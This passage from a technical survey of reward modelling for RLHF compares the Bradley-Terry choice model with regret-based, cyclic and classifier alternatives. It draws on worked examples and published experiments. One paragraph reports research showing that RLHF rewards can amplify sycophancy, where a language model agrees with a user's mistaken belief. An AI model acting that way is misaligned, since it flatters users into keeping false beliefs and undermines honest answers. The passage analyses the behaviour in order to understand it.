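$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j)$$

where R is the score an annotator would give after full consideration, β is how well the annotator notices the difference, and η is a pull towards one answer for some unrelated reason, such as its position on the screen. Take any set of win rates and any scores at all, including absurd ones. For each pair, some value of η reproduces the observed rate exactly, so the data can't rule those scores out.

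When η is zero, annotators split evenly if the two answers are equally good, but also if one contains a serious mistake that nobody notices. Bradley-Terry gives the answers equal scores in both cases. If annotators notice the mistake only slightly, more labels help, but the number needed grows with 1/β². Xing's lower bound implies that finding the better of two answers whose true scores differ by 1, with at most a 5% chance of error, takes at least 4 labels when β is 1 and more than 300 when β is 0.1, and that no number is enough when β is 0.

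How much this matters depends on how freely η can vary. If researchers could rule out such pulls, they could tell which answer was better in each comparison from the majority's choice. In the example above, those choices would give the correct order, even though the Bradley-Terry fit gets it wrong.

Some pulls on people's choices, such as the earlier preference for a confident tone, don't worsen the model's fit. In that example, each answer gets a bonus b that depends only on its own tone, and η is the difference between the two bonuses. If β is the same for every pair, Bradley-Terry fits perfectly with scores βR + b, so tests like those run on the Arena votes would not detect the pull.

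*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training affects one such bias, a preference for answers that agree with the user's mistaken belief. The idealised solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when this factor is larger, on average, for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreement adds 1 point of reward. Training raises the rate to about 40% if τ is 1, and to 93% if τ is 0.25. In the paper's experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed behaviour in every configuration considered. A choice model that only fitted the annotators' choices better would learn the same bias.

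### When annotators disagree

In Xing's example, everyone shares values and differs only in what they notice. Annotators who want different things cause the same problem as the earlier mix of careful and random ones. Pooling their choices averages their probabilities, and the log odds of those averages generally no longer add across comparisons as the Bradley-Terry model requires.

Disagreement among annotators can produce the same win rates as inattention. Suppose annotators never make mistakes, and 48% of them rank the answers A, B, C, 12% rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 88%, as before. The fitted model again ranks B first, although 60% of annotators rank A first.

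This time the result is easier to defend, since 40% of annotators ranked A last and only 12% ranked B last. Halpern and colleagues note that ranking by Borda score favours widely acceptable answers over polarising ones, which its critics see as a bias towards blandness. Whether B should rank first therefore depends on why annotators chose as they did, which can't be inferred from the win rates.

Disagreement among people with consistent rankings can also produce majority cycles, as in Condorcet's paradox. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that the majority's choice in each pair get the higher score, whereas Bradley-Terry also requires the scores to match the exact choice rates. Assuming no ties, they prove that some set of scores meets their weaker requirement if and only if there is no majority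 cycle.

They then show that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers n grows. If at least three annotators each rank the answers at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. With three annotators, for example, any three answers form a cycle only 1 time in 18, but nine answers contain 84 groups of three, so the expected number of these cycles is between four and five.

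Liu and colleagues extend the result to annotators whose rankings follow a formula identical to Plackett-Luce, with weights that stay within fixed limits. Under Plackett-Luce, the win rates in an unlimited population follow Bradley-Terry exactly and contain no cycles. Cycles arise in a small panel because its majorities are a noisy sample of those rates. No scores can match every majority in a panel with a cycle, but this does not show that Bradley-Terry is wrong about the population.

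In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF works well in practice, even though its reward model can rank the majority's favourite below another answer, because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. If annotators label every pair exactly once, the fit ranks answers by the number of comparisons they won, so an answer that beat all the others comes first. If the labels form a complete ranking, the fit recovers it.

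The theorem is correct, but "majority" here means the single recorded label. With the win rates in Xing's example, one label per pair would show A beating both rivals about 36% of the time and B beating both about 35%, and the labels would form a cycle 24% of the time. The fit would follow the labels, but they would favour A only slightly more often than B. A real reward model generalises across prompts, so similar comparisons elsewhere probably act somewhat like repeated labels and restore the averaging.

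Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental". They suggest that developers who collect several labels per pair replace those labels with the majority choice before fitting the model. With Xing's rates, this would rank A first, but it would also treat a 60% majority the same as an 88% one.

### Near-certain preferences

Reward models also have to score pairs that annotators never compared, and they do this least reliably when the known preferences are almost unanimous. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) examines how the predicted rate at which i is preferred to j depends on the rates for i over k and k over j. Under Bradley-Terry, those two rates determine the predicted rate, because the log odds for i over j are the sum of the log odds for the other two pairs.

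Suppose i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that i beats j 67% of the time. If i beat k 99.99% of the time instead, the prediction would be 99.5%, and if i beat k 98.01% of the time, it would be 50%. A change of about one percentage point in how often i beats k can thus shift the prediction from a moderate preference to near certainty or to no preference.

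Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the sensitivity has no upper limit in Bradley-Terry or any other model that turns score differences into probabilities through a smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing curve from 0 to 1. But high sensitivity is uncommon. By their formula for Bradley-Terry, a small change in the first rate grows more than twofold for about 7% of all possible combinations of the two known rates, and more than tenfold for 0.3%. The practical risk depends on how often near-unanimous preferences occur in the data.

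Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons, the rate at which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and the first and third were never compared. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the model's preference probabilities from near 0 to near 1. Some of these jumps did not occur where the theory predicted, and the researchers suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training were the cause.

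A choice model that is only slightly wrong can noticeably distort the learned reward. Suppose the true log odds are 6 for i against k and −4 for k against j. These sum to 2, so i should beat j 88% of the time. If annotators click at random in 2% of comparisons, the observed log odds shrink to about 4.4 and −3.6. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those two comparisons would predict that i beats j 69% of the time, but the same annotators would choose i 87% of the time.

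## Experiments with rival choice models

One way to reduce these errors is to assume a choice model closer to how people choose. Such a model can still use the logistic formula, because the fault may lie in the quantity that the formula compares.

### Regret instead of summed reward

In robotics and games, annotators often compare short clips of behaviour, such as two stretches of driving. The usual model scores a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards r_t at each step:

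$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A} r_t - \sum_{t \in B} r_t\Big)$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available:

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{t \in A} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big], \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

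Here V\*(s) is the expected total future reward from following an optimal policy from situation s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in s and then following that policy. A clip made up of optimal actions has zero regret, and any other clip has positive regret.

Their example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. If a scrape loses 1 point and a crash loses 5, the first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second has −1, so the partial-return model predicts that people prefer the first clip 73% of the time. But the first driver turned a safe position into a certain crash, which gives a regret of 5, while the second did as well as possible and has a regret of 0. The regret model therefore predicts that people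 prefer the second clip 99% of the time.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned a delivery game in which a van crosses a grid. The van loses points for each move, gains 50 at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip.

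The regret model predicted preferences held out from fitting better than the partial-return model did, but neither predicted single choices well. The average logistic loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model gave the recorded choice a probability of roughly 57%, and the partial-return model gave it roughly 54%.

Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from training sets of different sizes. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually still produced a slightly higher return. In this game, a better choice model therefore reduced the number of preferences needed but made little difference to the trained system once data were plentiful.

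The two models differ more in theory. Knox and colleagues prove that learning from unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model recovers a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The partial return model lacks this guarantee. Suppose the van loses 1 point per step until it arrives. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change the comparison between any two clips of equal length, but the best policy is now never to arrive.

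Partial return can also fail if people choose without error. For example, suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning W points or losing 10, and the alternative is a safe option worth 0. Error-free annotators prefer a clip of a win to the safe clip, and the safe clip to a clip of a loss, whether W is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if W exceeds 10. Boltzmann noise helps because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of W.

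Calculating regret takes a lot of computation because it requires the optimal policy for each candidate reward, and the candidate changes throughout learning. Knox and colleagues approximate regret with a set of policies computed in advance. The regret model also assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when they lack expertise.

### Training annotators to fit the model

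Developers could instead keep the choice model and change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with similar grid games in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They showed some participants the partial return or regret of each clip, trained others to work out these values themselves, and changed only the question for a third group. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return question was which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the regret question was which reflected "better decision-making".

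The table gives the share of choices that agreed with an error-free version of the target model.

| Intervention | Target model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the values | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the values | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
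| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing participants the values had large effects, but it requires knowing the reward, which RLHF is used to learn. Training and rewording are practical, though those experiments had only nine or ten people per group. Both moved choices towards partial return. Only training in the same game clearly moved them towards regret, perhaps because untrained people already chose largely by regret. Participants who learned the regret rule and then a second game reported more difficulty concentrating than those who learned partial return.

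A better fit did not reliably produce a better reward. After training in the same game, people's choices matched partial return much more closely, but the rewards learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problem. In the new game, regret training did not change the fit but improved the learned rewards.

It is also unclear whether trained annotators still express their own preferences. People trained in the same game rated their agreement with the partial-return rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for the regret rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Training people to apply a rule they only partly agree with makes the data more consistent, but the reward then partly reflects the rule.

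The choice between regret and partial return hardly matters for ordinary chatbot training because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single step. If answer y to prompt x is one action that ends the task, its regret is V\*(x) − r(x, y). V\*(x) is the same for the two answers being compared, so it cancels and leaves the usual Bradley-Terry formula. The distinction could matter if annotators compared parts of long conversations or tasks with many steps.

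### Models that allow cycles

Regret still gives every clip one score, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. A general preference model drops that requirement by predicting a win probability for each pair. Without a score to maximise, training needs another goal, and a common one is to find a policy that no other policy beats on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that an annotator prefers an answer from π to one from π′. A policy that solves this problem is a Nash equilibrium, a term from game theory for a position from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, credit Munos and colleagues with introducing the approach to language models as Nash learning from human feedback.

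If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, any fixed answer loses to one of the others. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent. In the earlier example where Bradley-Terry ranked B above A, the Nash policy would always give A, because A beats both rivals 60% of the time. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the annotators were inattentive or disagreed with each other.

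Early pairwise models read both answers together. Ranking K answers that way takes a number of evaluations that grows with K², and the prediction can change with the order of the two answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their General Preference Model (GPM), which they presented at ICML in 2025. It reads each answer once and gives it a vector instead of a score. In two dimensions, answers with vectors (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) have log odds

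$$s(y_1 \succ y_2) = a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the result, as it should. If b is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to a₁ − a₂, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If three answers have vectors of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle, each beats the next about 70% of the time, so the preferences form a cycle. More dimensions allow more complicated patterns.

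Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cyclic preferences from existing ratings of answers, for example by letting honesty decide one comparison and helpfulness another. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences in each dataset, while Bradley-Terry predicted between 50% and 63%. Bradley-Terry could not have exceeded 67%, because no set of scores can match more than two of the three preferences in a cycle. The experiment confirms that GPM can learn cycles, but it doesn't measure how common they are among annotators, because the researchers constructed them.

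On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, GPM raised the average accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model from 74.9% to 82.3%. The gain was much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, from 90.6% to 91.9%. Both GPM scores are the best among four vector sizes.

Huang and colleagues retrained both methods on the same data and found that the advantage nearly disappeared on RewardBench 2, where most tasks involve picking the best of four answers. With the smaller model, Bradley-Terry scored 55.9% and the two versions of GPM scored 55.3% and 56.4%. With the larger one, Bradley-Terry scored 70.1%, and GPM scored 70.1% and 69.7%.

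Huang and colleagues add an ordinary score to GPM. In this hybrid, the log odds are a score difference plus a cyclic term. They prove that GPM with a fixed number of dimensions can't always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle, whereas the hybrid can if that answer's score is high enough. The best hybrids reached 57.6% and 71.0% on RewardBench 2, about a point above the best alternative.

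Cycles may not explain even this gain, because a single score could in principle pick the better of two answers, or the best of four, every time. The theory behind the hybrid also requires the vectors in its cyclic part to average zero, and in one trained model they didn't. That part may therefore also have captured some of the ordinary ranking, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

The results after policy training are also mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct by self-play. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the preference model estimates how well each does against the others, and training makes the more successful answers more likely. GPT-4-turbo then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to instructions. After three rounds, GPM produced a higher raw win rate than Bradley-Terry in all four comparisons, but a lower one in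 all four after the benchmark corrected for length. In one comparison, the win rate was 45.6% with GPM and 42.1% with Bradley-Terry before the correction, and 36.1% and 40.0% after it. The answers from the models trained with GPM were between 17% and 65% longer, so much of GPM's apparent advantage probably came from the judge's bias toward long answers.

Huang and colleagues report that a policy trained with their hybrid won 46.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, against 40.9% for one trained with Bradley-Terry. But they also changed the training algorithm to emphasise the score early and the cyclic term later, so the choice model accounts for only part of the difference.

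### Whether the right order is enough

It's also possible that the choice model needn't be accurate. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. Any order-preserving transformation of the true reward would then be good enough, even if it predicts the wrong choice rates.

Best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, depends only on the order of the scores. RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the original model also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and the penalty's weight, τ, is 1. The idealised policy then favours the higher-scoring answer by about 2.7 to 1 if the scores differ by 1, and by about 20 to 1 if they differ by 3.

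Sun and colleagues propose replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier. Each comparison is split into two training examples, with one answer labelled a winner and the other a loser. The classifier learns to predict whether an answer won from that answer alone, and the predicted log odds of winning are used as the reward.

The researchers compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. Existing reward models labeled the data in place of human annotators, with between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. The researchers trained small reward models on numerical representations of the answers, used each to choose the best of 500 answers, and scored the chosen answer with the reward model that had supplied the labels. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell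 less as more labels were wrong, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong.

The simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, in that their chance of labeling a pair correctly was a logistic function of the true score gap. The experiments therefore don't test what happens when the model is wrong, but they show that a classifier can beat the Bradley-Terry loss even on data that fit the model. Best-of-500 selection also suits the argument, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

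The classifier would not prevent the earlier ranking reversal either. With unlimited data, it learns each answer's overall chance of winning, so it also ranks B first. Sun and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that annotators' accuracy depends only on the size of the true score gap.

A larger improvement came from changing which answers annotators compared. Comparing answers to different prompts usually produced better reward models than comparing two answers to the same prompt, especially when the two answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. A simulated annotator can easily compare answers to different prompts because it already has a score for every answer. People might find it harder to judge whether a recipe answers one prompt better than an explanation of a tax rule answers another.

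A longer version of the work, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), gives a different interpretation of the random errors from which Bradley-Terry can be derived. Under this interpretation, each annotator has a fixed personal bias for or against every answer and always makes the same choice, so the randomness comes only from which annotator sees the pair. This suits people with stable opinions but fits poorly with the retest, in which people often changed their choices.

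### Robust fitting and response times

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep a simple reward-based model but use a more flexible one to help fit it. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), works in four steps:

1. Train a flexible preference model, such as GPM, on the recorded comparisons.
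2. Calculate the simple model's usual loss on those comparisons.
3. Subtract the loss that the flexible model would predict for the same pairs of answers.
4. Add the loss that it would predict for new pairs sampled from the original language model.

If the original language model also produced the recorded answers, the last two terms cancel on average, so they don't change what the simple model learns from unlimited data. But they make the result depend less on which answers and labels happened to be in the dataset.

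Ye and colleagues compared VRPO with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, using a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, chose VRPO's responses 77–81% of the time. The gains on a second task, summarising Reddit posts, were modest.

The method is robust in a limited sense. Ye and colleagues prove that the trained policy's expected shortfall comes partly from the simple model being wrong and partly from random variation in the data. VRPO reduces only the second part. With enough data, it would still rank B above A in the earlier example. It also beat DPO in a test where the researchers simulated preferences with Bradley-Terry, so its advantage does not depend on the choice model being wrong.

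Response times might address the first part, because they add information that choices lack, as they did in the bar-judging experiment. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, describes how. Evidence accumulates noisily at an average rate v until it reaches a threshold a in favour of one option. With noise of unit variance,

$$\text{log odds} = 2av, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

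Suppose one person has v = 1 and a = 1, and another has v = 0.5 and a = 2. Both choose the better option 88% of the time, but the second takes four times as long. It takes response times as well as choices to distinguish a cautious person who finds the options hard to tell apart from a hasty one who finds it easy.

This would not remove every difference between annotators, since v depends on a person's ability as well as on the gap in quality. Also, someone comparing two long answers may spend most of the time reading them, so the total time would depend more on the answers' length and the person's reading speed than on the decision.

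### Current practice

Bradley-Terry is still the usual starting point in research. Huang and colleagues (2026) call it the standard and use it as a baseline, and *From Approximation to Emergence* presents it as the classical model for preference data. These works describe research practice, which may differ from what the largest developers do with their newest systems.

Several alternatives, including GPM and the regret model, also contain Bradley-Terry as a special case. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it from a more general probabilistic model under particular assumptions about how rewards are distributed. Other alternatives are closer to Bradley-Terry than they seem. Huang and colleagues point out that reward models which rate several qualities separately usually add the ratings into one number, so they still can't represent cyclic preferences.
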